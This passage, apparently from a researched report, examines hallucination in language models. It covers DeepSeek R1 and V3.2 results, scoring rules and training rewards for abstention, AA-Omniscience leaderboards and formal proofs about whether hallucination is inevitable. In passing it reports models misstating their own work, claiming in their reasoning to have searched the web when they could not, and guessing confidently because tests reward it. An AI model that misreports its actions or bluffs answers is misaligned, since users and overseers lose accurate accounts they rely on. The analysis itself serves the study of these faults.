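Model size may explain the conflict. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and that neither improved meaningfully at mathematics. As their replies grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. Of the three models Yao and colleagues tested that were trained with reinforcement learning alone, two have 7 billion parameters and one has 32 billion. The baselines also differ. Yao and colleagues compared R1 with a finished chat model, but compared the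 distilled models with pretrained models that had not yet been trained to chat.

They also looked for two faults in wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model keeps repeating the same mistaken idea in different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. DeepMath-Zero did this with a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon* and never reached an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a model distilled from R1 settled in its reasoning on Freddie Keppard, the reference answer, but then answered Fred Hager.

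DeepMath-Zero showed these two faults most often on SimpleQA, with flaw repetition in 17.8% of its wrong answers and think-answer mismatch in 4.6%. GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training, had rates of 5.6% and 1.0%. At least three-quarters of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers therefore had neither fault, so even for this model, most errors need another explanation. Yao and colleagues did not measure these faults in R1 itself.

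They also treat low accuracy as hallucination, which is a larger problem. The table counts abstentions and replies that get stuck in a loop as failures, although neither is a hallucination. Unfinished replies could therefore account for part of some models' steep fall on TriviaQA. R1's higher accuracy, similarly, shows that it recalled more facts than V3, but not that it made up fewer. Li and Ng found R1 less accurate than V3 on tests of misconceptions and of choosing between two answers.

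Yao and colleagues also report that models with only one kind of training lose internal information about whether their answers are right. Their evidence comes from simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. But nine of the ten accuracy figures for these classifiers are identical to the models' own accuracy on TriviaQA. That looks like a mistake in the table, so the claim needs better evidence.

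### From R1-0528 to V3.2

DeepSeek released an updated version of R1, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. The English announcement lists "Reduced hallucinations" without a figure (DeepSeek, 2025). GDN Online reported that a longer Chinese post put the reduction at about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarising.

The new version also reasoned for longer. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a copy of the model's documentation, states that the average reasoning length on AIME problems rose from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens. If longer reasoning caused R1 to add things to summaries, the problem should have become worse, though reasoning length on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to reasoning length on summaries.

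DeepSeek did not say in its English announcement which test or grader it used to measure the improvement, so the figure is hard to compare with Vectara's results. If the same reduction applied to R1's 14.3% under HHEM, the new rate would be between 7% and 8%, still about twice V3's. Accuracy on SimpleQA, which tests recall, fell from 30.1% to 27.8%, or about 100 fewer correct answers. R1-0528 therefore seems more faithful to supplied text than R1 but slightly worse at recalling facts, which is another reason to treat the two kinds of hallucination separately.

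DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model from December 2025, allows a cleaner comparison because it can answer with reasoning switched on (Reasoner mode) or off (Chat mode). Fan and colleagues ran both modes on HalluHard without web search. The table gives the hallucination rates.

| Field | Chat | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Research | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Medicine | 89.0% | 88.1% |
| Programming | 67.8% | 74.6% |
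| Average | 75.8% | 76.8% |

Reasoning lowered the hallucination rate by 1.5 points or less in law, research and medicine, which could be chance with at most 1,500 claims per field. In programming, the rate rose by 6.8 points. That rise is less likely to be chance, although the 600 replies came from only 200 conversations and so are not fully independent. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinated less in programming with reasoning, and its rate fell from 50.3% to 41.2%.

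Reasoning also affected abstention differently in the two companies' models. On the 350 short questions that Fan and colleagues asked separately, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure facts. They report the opposite trend for DeepSeek and suggest that more effective thinking makes a model more aware of what it does not know. Without a separate measure of how effective the thinking is, this explanation comes close to restating the result.

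The doubt may appear in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with other reasoning models. The *FlagEval Findings Report* describes this as common among the reasoning models it tested, which included several from DeepSeek. Many leading models also claimed in their reasoning to have searched the web when they could not.

V3.2's results are better evidence about reasoning than any comparison of R1 with V3, because V3.2's two modes belong to one model, while R1 and V3 differ in all of their post-training. The results suggest that reasoning by itself neither causes nor prevents most of a DeepSeek model's hallucinations, and that R1's additions to summaries are due more to how DeepSeek trained it. HalluHard does not test summaries, so confirming the cause of those additions would require testing one model's summaries with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek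 has since released a preview of V4, in April 2026.

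## Training and testing models to admit that they do not know

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. Each made up a different answer, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Valid replies would have included "Production Guild of Great Britain" and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing largely because the tests developers use to compare them give no credit for saying "I don't know".

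### When a guess pays

Like an outcome reward, a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply encourages guessing, because even an answer that is probably wrong scores more on average than "I don't know".

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, answering scores on average

p − (1 − p) · L

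and declining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues set L = t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Multiplying the average by 1 − t then gives p − t, so answering pays only when p is above t.

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should decline. At 80% it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. A test can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for declining instead of penalizing wrong answers. The model that is 60% sure would then average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by saying that it does not know.

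Examiners have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that the scoring rule should appear in the question, and they call this an open rubric. The right threshold depends on the stakes, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. A model given the rule can limit its guesses to questions where a wrong answer would do little harm.

Few prominent tests work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6. The count somewhat overstates the problem, because not all ten benchmarks consist of factual questions. IFEval, for example, includes requests such as summarising a Wikipedia page without using commas, for which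 "I don't know" would rarely be a suitable answer.

### Four models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to see how scoring affects the choice between a cautious system and a less cautious one. They tested each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answered the question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know".

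The table shows the effect of the check when the prompt did not mention scoring. The error rates follow from the published scores, because with a penalty of 1 a model's score is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

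The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, yet anyone ranking systems by accuracy would reject it for all four models.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The next table gives the average score per question with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

| Model | Neither | Rule stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
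| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model. The check helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than the rule did, and helped the other two about as much as the rule did, but it requires three calls to the model instead of one.

The models were badly overconfident at higher penalties. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so declining every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the prompt offered 75% credit for declining. The models generally declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough.

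Kalai and colleagues report that the mitigation helps at every penalty, including zero, when the rule is stated. But at zero, the model never abstained. Instead, it picked the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points. That is a fair way to handle a test that rewards guessing, but it does not show that a model can abstain on such a test without losing points. The experiment also involved no training. It shows which system would rank higher on a scoreboard, but not how much developers would change their models in response.

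### What a small GPT-5 model gave up

Comparing two OpenAI models by accuracy alone would miss a large difference in their errors. The table combines OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA figures for o4-mini and the small GPT-5 reasoning model with results from the later rerun by Kalai and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
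| OpenAI's figures | GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Rerun, no rule stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, no rule stated | GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, told to guess if unsure | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Rerun, told to guess if unsure | GPT-5 mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two comparisons, o4-mini is more accurate, but a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5 mini ahead on OpenAI's figures.

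The last row shows the newer model's results when it was told to guess. It then answered almost all the questions it had previously declined, which raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of these guesses were right. Its error rate had been low because it declined questions it would usually have got wrong, not because it could answer many more questions correctly than o4-mini.

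### How a model might know what it does not know

A threshold is useful only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Making that estimate can be easier than answering the question. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can decline, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough. This suggests that a small model can be good at abstaining, and that a larger one faces a harder judgment about what it partly knows.

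A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach 0% confidence to each answer and be perfectly calibrated. A user who ignored the confidence figures would be misled every time. To avoid hallucinating, the model also has to act on its confidence estimates by saying that it does not know when they are low.

Anthropic researchers found part of a mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku admits that it does not know an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the model's internal activity through features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group, labelled "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it.

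When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, which suppresses its "can't answer" features, and it replies "basketball". Michael Batkin is a name the researchers made up, so nothing suppresses those features and the model declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model apparently could not recall a real title. This would also explain why Fan and colleagues found models more likely to invent facts about obscure real artworks than about fictitious ones. However, the evidence comes from a few prompts in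 one model, and other models may work differently.

### Putting the penalty into training

The same scoring rule can be used as a training reward. *TruthRL*, whose results with an ordinary outcome reward appeared earlier, proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination.

The threshold also applies in GRPO, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. An abstention scores 0, so training reinforces it whenever the average is below zero. With a penalty of L for wrong answers, this happens exactly when the share of right answers among the attempts that gave an answer is below t. In the earlier group of 4 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, a penalty of 1 lowers the average to −0.25 and raises the advantage of an abstention from −0.58 to +0.30. The model can then also learn from questions it never answers correctly, because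 an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer. This only works if the model sometimes abstains, which is why Gao and colleagues could not retrain a model to abstain once it had stopped completely.

Every method of this kind withholds some correct answers. The fairest measure of this loss is the share of withheld answers that would have been right. If that share is below the user's threshold, declining was worthwhile. The table estimates the share for the methods with suitable figures, in percentage points of all questions. The second row covers the experiment in which Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar facts.

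| Method | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Share of withheld answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, free to decline | 5.8 | 55.9 | 9% |
| PaLM 2, trained to decline | 7 | 35 | 17% |
| GPT-5, consistency check | 7 | 30 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, consistency check | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Grok 4, consistency check | 13 | 32 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, consistency check | 10 | 19 | 34% |

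All six trades are good for a user who wants answers that are at least 50% likely to be right, but the last two are not good for someone who is brainstorming and would accept a 25% chance.

The training methods described earlier also have drawbacks. Shi and colleagues' models solved slightly fewer competition problems, and models trained with *REIN* did not answer some questions.

### AA-Omniscience

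AA-Omniscience builds a penalty into its main score. With c correct answers, i incorrect, p partially correct and a abstentions, the score is

100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt encourages abstention but does not state the penalty, so the test does not use an open rubric.

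Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the original 6,000 questions, revise unclear ones and remove those it could not repair. One unclear question, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. The researchers acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 could favour OpenAI's models if the wording suits them.

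Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 paper scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39% each compared with 36% for Opus. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 had failure-to-abstain rates of 81% and 64%, respectively, while Opus's score implies a rate of about 49%.

Among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were clearly more accurate but not consistently better at abstaining. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better overall score than many models of similar or larger size. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that size and accuracy were still strongly linked among open-weight models in June 2026. Scaling up therefore seems to reduce the number of questions a model cannot answer, while its training largely determines whether it abstains or guesses on those that remain.

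However, a model with a low failure-to-abstain rate can still be wrong more often than right when it answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but it answered 16% of all questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

### Scores in 2026

Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It also replaced the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

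This matters when comparing GPT-5.5 with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On the first version, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had an accuracy of 57% and a failure-to-abstain rate of 86%, according to CodingFleet's compilation from May 2026. Artificial Analysis listed the same accuracy, then the highest of any model. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon had a failure-to-abstain rate of 11% and the highest overall score, 54, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard as of 1 November.

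A model's error rate is its failure-to-abstain rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not get right. For GPT-5.5, this is 0.86 × 43%, or 37%. The leaderboard's headline figures did not include Carbon's accuracy, but the other two numbers determine it. If c is the accuracy, then c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, so the accuracy is about 59% and the error rate is about 4.6%.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Failure-to-abstain rate | Error rate | Overall score |
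|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 4.6% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions, and its results differ by only a few points. This is evidence from only one model, but the change of test probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 86% and 11%. GPT-5.5 and Carbon gave similar shares of right answers, but GPT-5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong ones.

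Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest failure-to-abstain rate, at 4%. It was not among the top three overall, and the third-placed model scored 46, so Argon's accuracy was at most about 49%. It must have declined or only partly answered around half of the questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and most of the points it missed were for questions it did not answer. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong only about 7% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nonetheless took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

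OpenAI's next generation also abstained more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the first version of the benchmark, the failure-to-abstain rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by four points, so the error rate must have fallen by more than 44%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*).

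Some Claude models moved the other way. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8, and its failure-to-abstain rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, according to The Decoder. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the benchmark's first version. It gave 1.8 points more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that these changes cancelled out. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 came second on version 1.1 with a score of 48. Its accuracy at that setting was no higher than about 66%, so its error rate was at most about 18%.

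Which of these models scores best depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also makes many more errors, and on the version 1.1 figures it scores higher only at thresholds below about 35%.

Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and the failure-to-abstain rate for 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, since a prominent scoreboard now gives credit for abstaining. However, the formula can lower a model's score when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. If it learns to answer one of the declined questions correctly, its failure-to-abstain rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, and its contribution to the index falls slightly, from 8.36 points to 8.35.

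### Objections

A model that never answers makes no errors, so a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers can rank it above models that try. In the 2025 results for AA-Omniscience, a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty, so that answering would raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one in three, rather than one in two. The problem has shrunk as models have improved, because the leaders now score far above 0. The failure-to-abstain rate is still misleading on its own, since a model could bring it to zero by refusing every question.

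A model can also be confident and wrong. The consistency check misses any error that the model makes twice. After the check, Claude Opus 4.5 still got 20% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, more than a third of the answers it gave. Training that penalizes wrong answers can teach a model to admit when it is unsure, but this does not help when the model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact.

Many users may prefer an answer to an admission that the model does not know. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions. The share should be lower in everyday use because those questions are meant for experts. Even so, a company may worry that people will switch to a chatbot that always answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. Their open rubric works in a test because the examiner can write the rule into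 the question. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to infer the stakes from the request, an ability that a test with stated stakes does not measure.

The rule also works poorly for long answers. Suppose an answer contains 20 independent claims and the model assigns each a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a threshold of 75%, the model should decline the whole question, even though its estimates imply that about 19 of the claims are true. A careful person would give the claims they were sure of and leave out or flag the others. Kalai and colleagues say that their division of answers into right, wrong and declined is deliberately simple, and that tests should also handle phrases such as "I would guess".

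Scoring each claim separately would let a model leave out only the claims it doubts, but many safe statements could then outweigh one serious error. Artificial Analysis is stricter in its version of a test of legal work from the legal AI company Harvey, giving no credit to a document that contains any material hallucination.

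## Is hallucination inevitable? The proofs and the replies

A model that learns to decline questions can avoid some hallucinations, but researchers disagree about whether any model can avoid all of them. Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI answered in September 2025 that it is not, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "inevitable", which can mean that:

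- every model gets some input wrong;
- every model gets a noticeable share of people's actual questions wrong; or
- every model must state falsehoods, even if it is free to decline.

These claims need different evidence. A model that fails only on questions nobody will ever ask is imperfect but still usable, and a model that knows very little can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. The singleton bound implies a noticeable error rate only for models that stay calibrated.

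### A truth built to contradict every model

The best-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), adapts a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It assumes that every input has exactly one correct output, given by a ground-truth function f. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, the model's output differs from f's on at least one input.

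The proof makes one numbered list of the models and another of all possible inputs, then records each model's output for each input in a table. Here is a small example with three models, one of which always declines to answer.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 2 | 6 |
| Model 1 | 5 | **1** | 1 |
| Model 2 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | **"I don't know"** |
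| Correct output | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The last row comes from the diagonal, in bold. For each input, the correct output is chosen to differ from the reply of the model with the same number. If that reply is a number, the correct output is one more than it, and otherwise it is 1. Model 0 is then wrong on input 0, model 1 on input 1, and so on, however long the list is. A model at different stages of training takes up several rows, so more training does not help.

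A small change makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs. The correct output for input n is chosen to differ from the replies of models 0 through n, for example by adding one to the largest of them. The last row becomes 5, 3, 7. Model 0 is then wrong on every input, model 1 on every input from 1 onwards, and so on.

The proof is valid, and the list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues say that this covers all existing language models. But the proof constructs the truth, f, from the models' answers. It shows that for any such list there is some possible truth that every model on it gets wrong, not that the models are wrong about the actual world. In this version of the proof, f is itself computable, so some program that isn't on the list gets every input right.

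In the singleton theorem's argument about birthdays, the answers are also chosen after training, but at random, so the result is an error rate. The proof here uses the worst-case answers instead and gives no error rate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities.

Xu and colleagues' definition also counts declining as hallucination. Model 2 never outputs anything false, yet it "hallucinates" because its reply differs from the correct output. A true answer worded differently from the correct output also counts as hallucination. Xu and colleagues later say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, which contradicts their definition. They then restrict their practical conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer a question from outside their training data. Such a model may decline any number of questions first, but once it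 answers one, they can construct a ground truth that makes the answer wrong.

They also list natural problems that are too hard for current models, so the case does not depend entirely on artificial truths. One is to write out every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet, which for n = 100 means more than 10³⁰ strings. A model that replies that the list is too long fails the task without making anything up.

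### Questions that no program can always answer

Another argument starts from the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies this result to language models.

Suppose a model could correctly label every program as "stops" or "runs forever". We could then write a program that runs the model on the program's own code and does the opposite of the label. If the label is "stops", the program loops forever, and if it is "runs forever", the program stops. Either label is wrong, so no such model exists.

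The contradiction depends on the model having only two possible answers. If it may also answer "I can't tell", and the program stops when it gets that reply, the answer is unhelpful but not false.

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the broadest claim of this kind in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. They argue that every stage of building and running a language model, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, and that no fact-checking mechanism can eliminate them.

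The argument's two premises are that no training set can contain every fact and that detecting hallucinations is at least as hard as the halting problem, so no program can do it perfectly. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that hallucination is inevitable, but notes that this argument is more about the limits of checking facts than about how a model produces its answers.

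Both premises are reasonable, but neither means that a model must produce false statements. A model that lacks a fact can output "I don't know." No checker can pass every true statement and block every false one, but a checker can block everything it fails to confirm, although it will then block many true statements too. "Non-zero probability" is also a weak conclusion, since one false answer in a trillion would satisfy it.

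*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines the limits of such caution in mathematics. It considers a consistent formal theory of arithmetic, strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, and a system that always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to each statement. No program can be such a system and say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. If one could, the statements that get a "yes" would form a set that contains everything the theory proves and nothing it refutes, and a program could tell what belongs to it. A theorem from 1958 rules out any such set. A program that always replies and never gives a wrong "yes" or "no" to these statements must therefore say "I don't know" to some that the theory proves or refutes.

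A program that never errs must therefore decline infinitely many statements that have a proof or a refutation, not only those the theory leaves open. If it declined only finitely many provable or refutable statements, a programmer could add the answers by hand and get a system that cannot exist.

A program that didn't always have to reply could search through all proofs, answer when it found one, and never be wrong. But it would run forever on any statement that the theory can neither prove nor refute. The obstacle also disappears for simpler theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can determine whether any statement in it is true, though Xu and colleagues point out that the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

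Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate. It does show that a program can avoid all false answers, even in a field where no program can answer everything, if it declines to answer some solvable problems.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never come up

Neither kind of proof accounts for how likely people are to ask the questions a model gets wrong. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on forever. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times.

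Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this idea into a theorem. They accept that, for some possible truth, every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. But they measure the probability of hallucination,

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S))

where S is a random question, h(S) is the model's reply and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable replies. They prove that a training method exists that can bring this probability as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the truth is. The result holds under these conditions:

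- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as users' questions.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues say that it would be enough for the most common answer to each question to be acceptable.
- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also needs a limit on how often long questions come up.

The training method is rote memorisation. It stores every question with its answer, repeats the stored answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty reply. As the training data grow, fewer of the questions it is later asked are missing from its store. This agrees with the singleton bound, which also falls towards zero as fewer facts appear only once in the sample.

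The amount of data required is impractically large and grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 27 characters, the formula requires more than 10²⁵ examples to cover questions of up to 17 characters, about the length of "What is language?". Suzuki and colleagues show that no method could do much better without assumptions about how language works or what the truth is like. They argue that a practical problem with hallucination must come from the data or the algorithm, because the diagonal argument does not set a minimum error rate. They do not offer the theorem as a plan for building a chatbot.

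That reply succeeds against the diagonal argument, but it does not show that developers can collect enough data to make the hallucination rate negligible. Its first condition is also hard to meet, because people constantly ask about things that happened after training. And a tiny average probability of hallucination is less reassuring if someone is deliberately searching for the inputs that cause it.

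The empty reply counts as a hallucination in this framework unless it is acceptable. If it counted as an abstention, the same table of memorised answers would never hallucinate, however little data it had.

### A system that looks things up or declines

Such a table closely resembles the lookup system in OpenAI's 2025 preprint, which answers from a database and a calculator and declines all other questions. If every entry in the database is true, this system is a counterexample to the claim that a language model must state falsehoods. It is harder to say whether it is still a useful language model.

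It qualifies under Suzuki and colleagues' definition, which covers any program that turns one string of text into another. But it fails at what pretraining rewards, as does a model that always declines to answer. OpenAI concludes in a heading of the preprint that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have been through pretraining alone. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues add that a finished model should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in their theorem's sense.

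The calculator shows that a system can go beyond its stored examples without error, since it can correctly add pairs of numbers that nobody has added before. Xu and colleagues would reply that it still hallucinates "in some formal world", because their proof lets them choose a truth that contradicts any answer, such as one in which 3 + 8 is not 11. This does not make the calculator less useful, because people use it for ordinary arithmetic.

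The database is more limited because its guarantee holds only while it matches questions exactly. If it contains only "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", it has to decline to answer "What's gold's symbol?". To be useful, the system must recognise when differently worded questions mean the same thing, and it can make mistakes, such as matching a question about one John Smith to an entry about another. Most of what people want from a chatbot, such as summaries, advice and new code, is also not in any database.

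Models can also make false claims when they decline to answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined to explain something that does not exist. In 23 of them, the model also made specific factual claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or invented. A bare "I don't know" would have avoided these errors, but users may not like it. Imamura cites experiments from 2024 in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

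The lookup system shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but it doesn't show whether real models can avoid it. They fall somewhere between that system and a model that always guesses.

### Writing only valid text, or all of it

A lookup table avoids falsehoods by repeating stored text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use a game to study whether a system can keep producing new text without ever writing anything invalid.

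In the game, a language is an infinite set of valid strings. An opponent secretly picks one language, K, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. The opponent then reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one. After each string, the algorithm tries to write a new string that belongs to K. Nobody tells the algorithm whether it succeeded. It wins if, from some point on, it succeeds every time.

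Suppose K is either the set of all strings or the set of even-length strings, and every string so far has had an even length. The algorithm cannot determine which, because an odd-length string may still appear. But if it writes only even-length strings, its output belongs to K in either case.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can win for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying K is impossible in general. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains how the winning algorithm works. After n steps, the algorithm takes the first n candidates and keeps those that fit all the strings so far and nest inside each other, so that each contains the next. It then writes a string from the smallest one it kept. K eventually becomes one of the nested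 candidates, and every smaller one is contained in K, so from then on every string the algorithm writes belongs to K.

The algorithm gives up breadth, which means covering the full range of valid text. In the example, if K is the set of all strings, the algorithm writes no odd ones until it has seen one. With infinitely many candidates, it may narrow its output to smaller and smaller parts of K. Before K is among the nested candidates, the algorithm can also write strings that fit what it has seen but are not valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare these early errors to hallucination, and the later narrowing to mode collapse, a fault in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

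*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether the trade-off between breadth and validity is necessary, a question earlier work left open. Under its definition, roughly, an algorithm has breadth if the probability that it can produce every valid string it has not seen approaches 1 as the training sample grows. OpenAI's preprint summarizes this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or be unable to produce some valid text.

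Hron and colleagues' models made a similar trade in practice when they ran at a low temperature.

However, the trade-off matters less for answering questions than for tasks that need breadth, such as brainstorming or writing a varied set of examples. Someone who asks for a person's birthday needs only one valid reply, and "I don't know" is valid. The theorem about winning the game also doesn't cover arbitrary facts. If the number of people is unlimited and each could have any of 365 birthdays, no countable list can include every possible version of the truth.

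*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows an algorithm to keep making errors at a fixed rate. It shows that for every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can handle at that combination but not at any stricter one. Tolerating errors therefore makes some tasks possible that otherwise would not be. It is still not known when an algorithm can gain breadth by hallucinating more.

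### Does every extra token add to the risk?

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, gave a simpler reason for pessimism in 2023. If each token has a probability e of being an error, an answer of n tokens is free of errors with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

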